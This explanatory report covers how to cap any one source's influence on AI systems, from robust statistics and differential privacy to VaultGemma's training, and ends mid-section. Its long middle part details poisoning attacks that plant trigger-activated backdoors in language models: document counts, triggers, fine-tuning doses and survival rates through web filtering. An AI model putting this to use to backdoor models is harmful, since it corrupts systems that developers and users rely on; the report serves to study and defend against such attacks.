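# Bounding the influence any single source can exert on an AI system's decisions

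## What it means to limit a source's influence

Bounding the influence of a single source means building an AI system so that no one source can change the result by more than a stated amount. Most AI systems combine material from many sources to reach their decisions. A language model learns from text by millions of writers and then from people who rate its answers. Once in use, it may read web pages, consult other AI agents and call software tools. Work on bounding influence draws on voting theory, the mathematics of data privacy and robust statistics, which since the 1960s has studied estimates that remain reliable when a few measurements are wildly wrong.

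A *source* is a person, document, agent or tool whose input can affect the system's decision. Limits rarely apply to sources directly. They apply instead to accounts on a rating site, sequences of text in a training procedure, or passages in a search assistant. This report calls the thing a limit applies to a *unit*. A person with six accounts is one source but six units, and a guarantee that holds for each account does not hold for that person.

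The *influence* of a unit is the largest change in the result that replacing its input can cause. If f is the rule that turns the whole set of inputs x into a result, then

influence = max |f(x) − f(x′)|

where the maximum runs over all pairs x and x′ that differ in one unit. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, call this quantity sensitivity, and point out that it is a property of f alone, whatever data someone happens to have collected. A *cap* is a rule that keeps influence below a stated bound.

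Researchers can also measure influence on the inputs at hand, but this gives a much weaker result. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models read four conflicting sources, and computes one source's share of the total influence, where 25% would mean equal weight. That share was at or below 25% when the source made a bare claim, but reached 77–92% in marketing and public health when the 
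claim came with valid methods and statistics. Some of that extra weight is deserved, since good methods are a reason to believe a claim, but nothing in the set-up stops the share from going higher. *ProvenAI* (2026) measures influence by deleting one document at a time and comparing the answers, and warns that a low score does not prove that the document had no effect. Deletion also tests only the document as it stands, and a hostile text in its place might have far more influence.

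### Eleven raters

Suppose eleven people rate a product out of 10. Ten of them give it 7, and the eleventh types 1,000. The mean is 1,070 divided by 11, or about 97. The eleventh rater could have typed a million instead, so each rater's influence on a plain mean is unlimited.

One repair is to clip every score to the range 0 to 10 before averaging. The 1,000 becomes 10, and the mean becomes 80/11, about 7.3. The bound on influence takes two steps to derive. After clipping, replacing one score changes the sum by at most the width of the range, which is 10. Dividing by the number of raters, n, gives

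influence of the clipped mean = range / n = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

The eleventh rater shifted the result by only 0.27 from what an honest rating of 7 would have given, because the maximum shift of 0.91 requires changing a rating from one end of the scale to the other.

The derivation assumes that the range is fixed in advance, because a rater can shift a range computed from the scores. The bound is also weak when n is small. For an item with a single rating, range/n is the whole range. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, address this problem by requiring that removing any one voter's input change each score by less than a limit L, however few people vote. Replacing an input means removing it and adding another, so the limit on replacement is 2L. They prove that neither the plain mean nor the plain median meets this condition.

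The median is the sixth of the eleven scores in sorted order, which is 7, and the outlier seems to have had no effect on it. The mean is still used because it is efficient. Dwork and Lei (2008) note in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* that the mean converges faster than any other estimator when the data follow a normal distribution, though one outlier can move it arbitrarily far. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, studied normal data with some contamination and found that the most robust estimators lie between the mean and the median.

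The standard measure of how much contamination a rule can take is its *breakdown point*, the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can push the result arbitrarily far. Frank Hampel, another founder of the field, introduced it in a 1968 thesis and defined it in print in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). According to Hampel's *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), it was meant to accompany the influence curve, which describes how an estimate responds to a tiny amount of contamination at a given point. The curve is a linear approximation, and the breakdown point indicates how far from the ideal data the approximation remains useful. Hampel's rule of thumb is that the approximation is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point.

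*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines the breakdown point of a finite set of inputs as the smallest fraction that someone must alter to push the result without limit. For the mean of eleven scores, altering one is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/11. For the median, five corrupt raters still leave six honest ones, and the sixth-ranked score cannot lie outside the honest range. With six corrupt raters it can, so the breakdown point is 6/11. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses the other common convention, the largest fraction of corrupt inputs the rule can withstand, and its formula gives 5/11 for the median of eleven scores. Both figures for the median approach one half as the number of raters grows.

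Davies and Gather prove that, in the limit of large samples, one half is also an upper bound for any rule where adding a constant to every input adds the same constant to the result. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives the intuition. If half the inputs are a and half are b, either half could equally well be the honest one.

The clipped mean exceeds this ceiling because its result stays between 0 and 10 even if all eleven raters lie. Davies and Gather note that knowing the range in advance can give a breakdown point of 1 in this way. This is clearly not much of an achievement, and it shows that the breakdown point is the wrong measure to use on a bounded scale.

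Ranking the rules by influence gives a different order than ranking them by breakdown point. If six raters give a score of 0 and five give 10, the median is 0, but it jumps to 10 if one rater switches from 0 to 10. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) uses this construction to show that the median's worst-case sensitivity is the entire range of scores, even though a single entry barely changes it on typical inputs. The median therefore has a far better breakdown point than the plain mean, but with eleven raters its worst-case influence is eleven times that of the clipped mean. Which rule is safer depends on whether the honest raters roughly agree.

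### Three families of cap

The first family of methods, clipping and averaging, suits quantities that can be added up, such as scores or the numerical updates that adjust a model during training. Every unit keeps some influence, and the bound on that influence shrinks as the number of units grows.

The second method is to take a median or a vote. A vote works when the inputs are labels or answers that can't be averaged. If eight of eleven voters choose A and three choose B, A still wins six to five after two voters switch to B, but B wins if a third switches. The protection therefore depends on the margin, and a close vote offers almost none.

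The third family acts earlier, on how a source's input reaches the decision. *Isolation* means processing each source separately, so that one source cannot alter how the system reads the others. This is especially important for language models, because one passage can change how the model interprets ten others placed beside it. *Narrowing the channel* means restricting what a source can send. If the rating form had offered only the whole numbers from 0 to 10, nobody could have entered 1,000. Similarly, a program can accept only a date or a yes-or-no answer from a tool, not free text. A source can still send a false message through a narrow channel, and a false "yes" may be all an attacker needs. Designers often combine the families, for example by isolating the sources and then taking a vote among the separate results.

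### Three kinds of guarantee

Two systems can both limit influence and still promise quite different things.

A bound on how much one source can change the probability of any outcome covers every possible set of inputs, and in that respect it is the broadest of these guarantees. Dwork and colleagues obtain it by adding random noise in proportion to the sensitivity, which is the most that one source can change the result. For the clipped mean of eleven scores, noise with an average size of 0.91 ensures that replacing one rater's score changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. Less noise gives a larger factor. This guarantee is the basic form of differential privacy, and it weakens as more raters act together. For three raters, the factor is e³, about 20. The method is also useful only when the sensitivity is low. Nissim and colleagues observe that noise scaled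 to the median's worst-case sensitivity would destroy all the information in the median.

A *certificate* is a proof that no change to up to k units could alter one particular output. Nissim and colleagues give the bound needed to certify a median, showing that changing k entries can move it no further than the entries k places below and above the middle of the sorted list. In the list of ten 7s and one 1,000, the entries four places either side of the middle are both 7, so the median stays at 7 whatever any four raters do. The entry five places above the middle is the 1,000, so the certificate does not cover five changes. The panel split between 0 and 10 also uses the median but gets no certificate at all.

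The remaining kind of limit concerns incentives. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people whose judgements train a model and who may misreport them to steer it. A method is strategyproof if none of them can expect to gain by misreporting, and approximately strategyproof if the possible gain is below a stated amount. Suppose a rater believes the product deserves a 9, wants the published score to be as close to 9 as possible, and knows that the other ten raters have said 7. An honest 9 gives a clipped mean of 7.18 and an exaggerated 10 gives 7.27, so exaggerating brings the score slightly closer to 9. The median is 7 in both cases, so the rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

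Limiting what a source can gain by lying does not necessarily limit its influence. A system that always obeys one fixed person is strategyproof, since that person has no reason to lie, but it gives that person all the influence. The clipped mean limits everyone's influence, but sources can still gain by exaggerating. Incentives also do not restrain a saboteur who wants a bad result.

### The cost common to every cap

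Suppose that the eleventh rater reports 0 because the product caught fire. The clipped mean falls from 7 to about 6.4, and the median stays at 7. If a competitor's employee had reported 0 out of malice, the eleven numbers would have been the same, so any rule that uses only those numbers must give the same result in both cases. The system's *responsiveness* is how readily it changes its answer when one or a few sources provide correct new information. A tighter cap reduces responsiveness. Clipping to the range 6 to 8 would cut each rater's influence from 0.91 to 0.18, but the fire report would then lower the mean by only 0.09.

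Better engineering cannot remove the difficulty of telling a malicious source from an honest but unusual one. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) considers many computers training one model together, one of which sends an update unlike the rest. That computer may be malicious, or it may hold rare and valuable data. Because the two cases can look the same, the paper proves a lower bound on the error of any method, which holds however long training runs. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) reaches a similar bound by constructing two learning problems that have different correct answers but for which a robust rule returns the same result. Both arguments depend on honest participants differing from one another. If honest sources all agreed, a lone dissenter would have to be wrong, and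 capping each source's influence would not make the system less responsive.

Votes among AI agents raise the same problem. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examines debates between language models in which majority voting suppresses a correct minority answer, and how a system might detect such cases. Detecting them requires evidence beyond the vote count. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) covers the extreme case, where most of the data may be corrupt. The learner can then return a short list of possible answers instead of one, or use a small amount of verified data to choose between them. In the rating example, getting verified data would require someone to inspect the product.

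### When several units act together

A *coalition* is a set of units working towards the same goal, whether they belong to one source or several. If each unit's influence is at most L, then k units can move the result by at most k times L, because replacing their inputs one at a time changes the result by at most L at each step. How far the result actually moves as k grows differs greatly between rules. The table gives the results when some of the eleven raters report 1,000 and the rest report 7.

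| Raters reporting 1,000 | Plain mean | Mean after clipping to 0–10 | Median after clipping to 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3 | 7.3 | 7 |
| 3 | 277.8 | 7.8 | 7 |
| 5 | 458.4 | 8.4 | 7 |
| 6 | 548.6 | 8.6 | 10 |

The clipped mean starts to drift with the first false report, while the median stays the same until the sixth and then jumps to the top of the scale. One person could produce the bottom row by registering six accounts under false names, known as Sybil identities.

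Judging a cap in a working system requires knowing what it guarantees, for which unit, and what the system loses by using it, especially when a lone source is right. It also requires knowing what a coalition can do, since few attackers have to work through a single unit.

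## How 250 documents changed models of every size tested

Developers usually train language models without limiting how much any one document can influence them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested what an attacker can do in that situation, working with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that 250 harmful documents were enough to change the behaviour of models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns).

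*Data poisoning* means placing or altering training data to change what a model learns. The aim here was a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

Earlier poisoning studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. For the largest model in this experiment, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used. If attackers needed that many, the volume of clean text would protect large models.

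### The experiment

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient ratio for a given computing budget. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text, to vary the amount of text separately from model size, which made eight combinations in all. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

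Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, to teach a model to produce gibberish after the phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text.

To measure success, they had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. For a text of T tokens,

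perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token in position t. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a very high perplexity. The researchers counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably degraded.

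The backdoor failed in models of every size with 100 poisoned documents but worked in all of them with 250, when the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

The word "near-constant" in the paper's title is accurate, since the models differed somewhat. In Anthropic's published curves, the smallest model trained with 250 documents showed the effect last and most weakly. It ended with a rise of about 240, while the two largest reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes followed almost the same path. The experiment tested only three quantities, so it cannot locate the threshold exactly, but nothing in it suggests that larger models need more poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

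### Other behaviours and later stages of training

The researchers then tried a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from copies its developers had saved during training, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack succeeded at similar rates in runs with the same number of poisoned samples, whatever their share of the data. It needed more samples only when many of them were packed into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update to the model. This is perhaps because the model needs several successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

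The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, where a German backdoor took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at all three dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000.

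A formula fitted to the Llama results shows how weak the effect of clean data was. With k poisoned examples among n in total,

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

To keep the success rate fixed, 0.86^k × log n must stay the same. Raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies log n by 5/3, and an attacker can offset that by adding between three and four examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

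The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on the training settings. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. When the researchers cut GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Smaller updates make poisoning harder, but they also reduce what the model learns from each honest example.

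### Why a cap on share loosens as the data grows

Suppose a developer lets no contributor supply more than 0.001% of the training tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so a contributor could supply about one of them for every 168 million training tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents allowed by a 0.001% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
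| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The cap would stop protecting models as the training data grows. For the smallest model, it would limit the attacker to fewer than 100 documents, and attacks with 100 failed in every run. For the largest, it would allow six times the number that worked.

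The breakdown point is also a share, so it can mislead in the same way. Breaking a median takes more corrupted inputs as the dataset grows, but a few hundred documents installed this backdoor whether the model trained on 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. A cap on the number of documents, such as 50 per contributor, would not loosen as the dataset grows, although someone with five accounts could still place 250.

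### How far the backdoor fades

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Souly and colleagues continued for at least 1,700 more updates, and the success rate fell at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned data came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

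Targeted training worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in Pythia. This test favours the defender, however, because the researchers already knew which behaviour to train against, unlike a developer who does not know that a backdoor exists.

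### Harder behaviours need more documents

Anthropic claims that the number of documents needed is nearly constant across model sizes only for simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

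A later experiment supports this caution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the backdoor as successful if any attempt included the attacker's chosen command. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% in every run at all three sizes. With 2,500, it was 1.4% in a single run of the largest model and at most 0.1% in the smaller ones.

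The effects of larger doses did survive the clean training. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens, the more effective of two kinds of trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts for the 4-billion model and 13.1% for the smallest. All three sizes had trained on the same amount of text, so neither count nor share can explain the gap, and the larger models were more vulnerable. The runs with less poison do not establish whether count or share matters more for this behaviour, because they used one seed each and gave erratic results. For example, 50,000 documents produced a success rate of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion model but 0.8% in the 4-billion one.

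*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test, with 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether a backdoor took hold, but the threshold was higher, so the figure of 250 applies only to one behaviour in one setting. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000.

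### When share matters

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found an attack whose success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. They fine-tuned models on data that covertly conveyed a fondness for Catholicism, and 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. General damage to a model also depends on the poisoned share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text and found a relative increase of roughly C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a vary with the model and the length of training.

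Clean data may counteract poison only when both concern the same inputs, which would explain all these results. Ordinary text almost never contains an attacker's trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct the backdoor. Poison that gives a model a general preference or lowers its overall quality affects ordinary answers, so clean examples keep correcting it.

Some figures from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, are consistent with this. They trained models on web text that included a little material favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. A poisoned share of 0.01% was about 260,000 tokens for their 65-million-parameter model, and a share of 0.001% was about 284,000 tokens for their 709-million-parameter model. The shares differ tenfold, but the models' preference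 for the favoured company rose by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points. Presumably the clean text did little to correct the bias because little of it compared the two companies. Later training on clean conversations removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to answer in German. Every request for a list included the name Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, it gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

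Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model cannot learn which of them goes with German. It tends to associate German with the task, so the backdoor does not show when someone asks a different kind of question. The clean lists involve the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only cue. The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, but above that minimum, diluting them with clean data can make it stronger. A developer who checks a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could therefore miss the backdoor.

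### Getting documents into the training data

Souly and colleagues inserted the poisoned documents directly, so their result assumes that the poison survives collection and filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated how often poison posted in comments on public web pages would survive, using a simulation instead of posting on real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so placing 250 documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. The estimate relies on one openly published set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

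The type of poison also matters. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison of the kind used in the October 2025 experiment, but about two-thirds of false claims in ordinary prose survived.

Anthropic considers getting documents into the training data a bigger obstacle for attackers than producing enough of them. It notes that an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. A cap on the number of documents would therefore have to limit their length as well. Differential privacy avoids this problem when it limits the influence of each training sequence, a stretch of text with a fixed maximum length, but its guarantee is far weaker for 250 sequences combined.

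## Limiting each training sequence in VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters and a mathematical limit on how much any one sequence of training text could affect it. In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe it as the largest open model trained from scratch with such a limit. The limit applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, which are shorter than the average poisoned document in the 250-document experiment.

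The limit comes from differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect personal data but which also restricts what attackers can do. If a model would have turned out almost the same without a given text, the model reveals little about that text, and the text's author had little influence over the model.

### What ε and δ mean

Training involves randomness, so the same dataset can produce many different models. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

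P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The set S can stand for any property of the finished model, such as writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The parameter ε sets the factor by which one unit can change a probability, and δ adds a small allowance to that limit. The earlier example of the eleven raters used ε = 1 and δ = 0.

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, including one sequence in training can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small extra probability δ allows. If training without a certain sequence would produce a model that reveals a certain name one time in 1,000, training with it would do so at most about 7.4 times in 1,000.

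The limit is much looser for outcomes that were already fairly likely. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that when δ is zero, one unit can change a probability by at most tanh(ε/2). At ε = 2 that is 76 percentage points, enough to raise a probability from 12% to 88%.

VaultGemma's figures compare a dataset with a copy that has one sequence blanked out. Replacing a sequence takes two such steps, blanking the old text and filling in the new, so the factor for a replacement is e⁴, or about 55. The smaller, one-step factor of e² is the relevant one for an attacker who adds text, because the comparison is with a model trained without that text.

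Google also split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together, so a long article has several units and a few short posts may share one. Sinha and McKenna explain informally that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They add that limits per user would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to which user.

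### One step of training

Language models usually learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter changes that would most quickly reduce the model's errors on the batch. It then moves the parameters slightly in that direction.

DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), changes this procedure. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) lists four differences: the way examples enter a batch, the clipping of each example's gradient, the added noise, and a running account of the privacy loss. One step works as follows:

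1. Each sequence in the dataset enters the batch at random, with the same small probability.
2. The program computes a separate gradient, gᵢ, for each sequence in the batch.
3. If the length of gᵢ is greater than a fixed number C, the program shrinks it to length C and leaves its direction alone.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a normal distribution, with standard deviation σC, to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
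5. It divides by the expected batch size, B, and updates the model.

In symbols,

update = (1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC × z ]

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient and z is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Blanking out one sequence changes the sum by at most C, whatever the sequence contains. The accounting method then combines the privacy loss from all the steps into one ε and δ.

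Many developers already clip gradients to keep training stable, but they usually clip the gradient of the whole batch, which does not limit how much any single example contributes to it. Suppose a model has one parameter, and in a batch of 1,000 examples, 999 have a gradient of 1 and the last has a gradient of −10,000. The average is about −9, and clipping it to length 1 gives −1. Without the last example, the average would have been 1, so one example has reversed the update. If the program clips each example's gradient before averaging, the outlier counts as −1 and the average is 0.998.

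Clipping each example is still not enough to limit its influence without noise. A clipped example can change the model in the same direction every time it enters a batch, and these changes add up. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested this on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data, repeated each between 1 and 50 times, and then prompted the models with the text that came before each one.

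After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 94.7% of the planted values that had appeared 20 times. Clipping each example cut this to 38.7%, but the clipped model still reproduced every value that had appeared 50 times. For Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised the rate at 50 repetitions from 61.7% to 83.3%. When the researchers also added noise, with ε = 5, they recovered none of the planted values in 9,600 attempts across the four models.

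VaultGemma was one of the four. Its own guarantee covers only the pretraining data, and after ordinary fine-tuning it reproduced 45.8% of the values that had appeared 50 times. Adding noise during fine-tuning prevented this but made the model much less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 64% with clipping alone and 32% with noise, which is about the rate for guessing among the three possible answers.

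### How Google set the noise

VaultGemma's pretraining took 100,000 steps, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The large batch keeps the noise from drowning out what the model should learn. The program adds the same amount of noise to the sum however many sequences are in it, so dividing by a larger batch leaves less noise in the average. Here, that noise had a standard deviation of about a millionth of C in each parameter. With a batch of 500, it would have been about a thousand times larger.

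Large batches take a lot of computing power, and Sinha and McKenna advise developers to train a much smaller model with a much larger batch than they would without privacy protections. Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to save computing power for larger batches. Even so, VaultGemma's training processed about 53 trillion tokens on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. That is about 200 times as many tokens as the largest model in the 250-document experiment needed, although that model had 13 times as many parameters.

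Random sampling provides much of the protection. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering any given step and entered about four steps in all. Over those four steps, a sequence could add at most about 4C to the running total of the sums in any one direction. The noise in that direction builds up over all 100,000 steps to a standard deviation of 0.614C × √100,000, or about 194C. One sequence's maximum contribution is therefore around 2% of the noise's standard deviation. This rough estimate ignores how the model changes during training, but it suggests that a typical sequence is much better hidden than ε = 2 alone would imply.

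### How many poisoned sequences the guarantee covers

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what differential privacy implies for an attacker who can change k training items. They give every possible model a cost, which is zero or more and is lower the closer the model comes to what the attacker wants. Let J(D) be the expected cost after training on the clean data D, and J(D′) the expected cost after the attacker changes one item. When δ is zero, the proof takes two lines:

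J(D) = ∫₀^∞ P(cost of M(D) > a) da

≤ ∫₀^∞ e^ε × P(cost of M(D′) > a) da = e^ε × J(D′)

The first line uses a standard identity, that the mean of a non-negative quantity is the integral of its probability of exceeding a, taken over all a from zero upwards. The second applies the definition of differential privacy to the set of models whose cost exceeds a. Rearranging gives J(D′) ≥ e^(−ε) × J(D). An attacker who changes k items can do so one at a time, losing another factor of e^ε at each step, so for k changes

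J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(D)

If the cost is 1 when a backdoor fails and 0 when it works, the expected cost is the probability that the backdoor fails. With one poisoned sequence and ε = 2, that probability is at least 13.5% of its value without poisoning, which is a weak guarantee for a developer.

Ma and colleagues also prove a bound for negative costs, which is more useful when the attacker wants something that would almost never happen by chance. It implies that k changes can multiply the attacker's probability of success by at most e^(kε). The table applies both bounds to VaultGemma's ε, ignoring δ, and assumes that a model trained on clean data would have the backdoor one time in a million.

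| Poisoned sequences | Smallest share of the attacker's original cost that must remain | Highest possible chance of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 16% |
| 7 | 0.00008% | over 99.99% |

The protection against this backdoor is therefore strong for three sequences and almost gone by seven. Taking δ into account makes the bounds slightly weaker. With VaultGemma's figures, Ma and colleagues' version of the theorem for (ε, δ)-differential privacy allows the attacker's cost to fall to zero from 13 sequences onwards. Thirteen sequences hold about as much text as eight of the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment.

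The full set of 250 documents would fill about 410 sequences, or more if packing split documents across sequence boundaries, so kε would be about 820. The bound then guarantees only that the attacker's cost stays at or above e^(−820) of its original value, which is less than 10^(−350). With δ included, it guarantees nothing.

An attack can fail even when the bound is too weak to rule it out. Ma and colleagues attacked simpler private learners and succeeded when they could poison enough items, but the attacks had less effect than the theory allows. They suggest that differential privacy may be a stronger defence than their bounds indicate. The fine-tuning tests by Noor and colleagues are consistent with this. Fifty copies of a phone number at ε = 5 give a combined ε of 250, which is far too high for a useful guarantee, yet the researchers could not extract any of the numbers.

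The models in the 250-document experiment trained without differential privacy, so their results do not show how VaultGemma would respond to the same poison. If 410 poisoned sequences all pushed in exactly the same direction, they could add about 1,670C to the total, more than eight times the rough estimate of the noise's standard deviation. Actual poisoned sequences would not align exactly, and other text might counteract them. But the noise may still fail to hide the combined effect of several hundred sequences, even though it hides the effect of any one very well.

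### Certificates for single predictions

Ma and colleagues' theorem concerns an average over all the models that training might produce, and it does not establish whether a particular answer could change. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) uses differential privacy to certify individual predictions by image classifiers. The method trains hundreds of private models, each with fresh randomness, and counts how many choose each label. The most common label becomes the prediction, and its lead over the runner-up determines how many changes to the training data the certificate can cover.

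For example, suppose that 99% of the models choose "safe" and 1% choose "unsafe", with enough models to make those percentages reliable. At ε = 2, changing one training example can raise the share for "unsafe" to at most 7.4%, so most models would still choose "safe". Changing two could raise it to as much as 55%, so the certificate covers only one change.

Liu and colleagues sought larger certificates by analysing the sampling and noise directly, instead of multiplying ε by the number of changes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) identifies an error in this analysis, which assumed that r changed examples could move the sum of clipped gradients no further than one changed example could. They can move it r times as far, so the certificates that relied on this assumption are not valid as published.

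The 2026 paper corrects the calculation and develops a tighter method. The same training procedure satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, with δ shrinking as ε grows, so using a single pair discards information. The new method uses the whole curve of pairs. It also checks each possible mix of additions and removals separately, which gives R + 1 cases for R changes.

These certificates extend to backdoors, where the attacker alters both the training data and the input that the model later receives. Protecting the training data alone would not limit the effect of a trigger in the input, so the defender also adds random noise to the input. The method combines the two sources of randomness into one guarantee.

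The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits and small photographs, with a noise multiplier of 3, about five times VaultGemma's. The method would be hard to transfer to a language model. It assumes that the trigger changes the input only slightly, like a faint alteration to an image, but a trigger phrase can be any text. Certification also requires training many models, and repeating VaultGemma's pretraining hundreds of times would be prohibitively expensive.

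### What VaultGemma lost

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the older GPT-2. The table gives the models' percentage scores on tests of general knowledge (TriviaQA), choosing a sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), basic science (ARC-E) and everyday social situations (SIQA).

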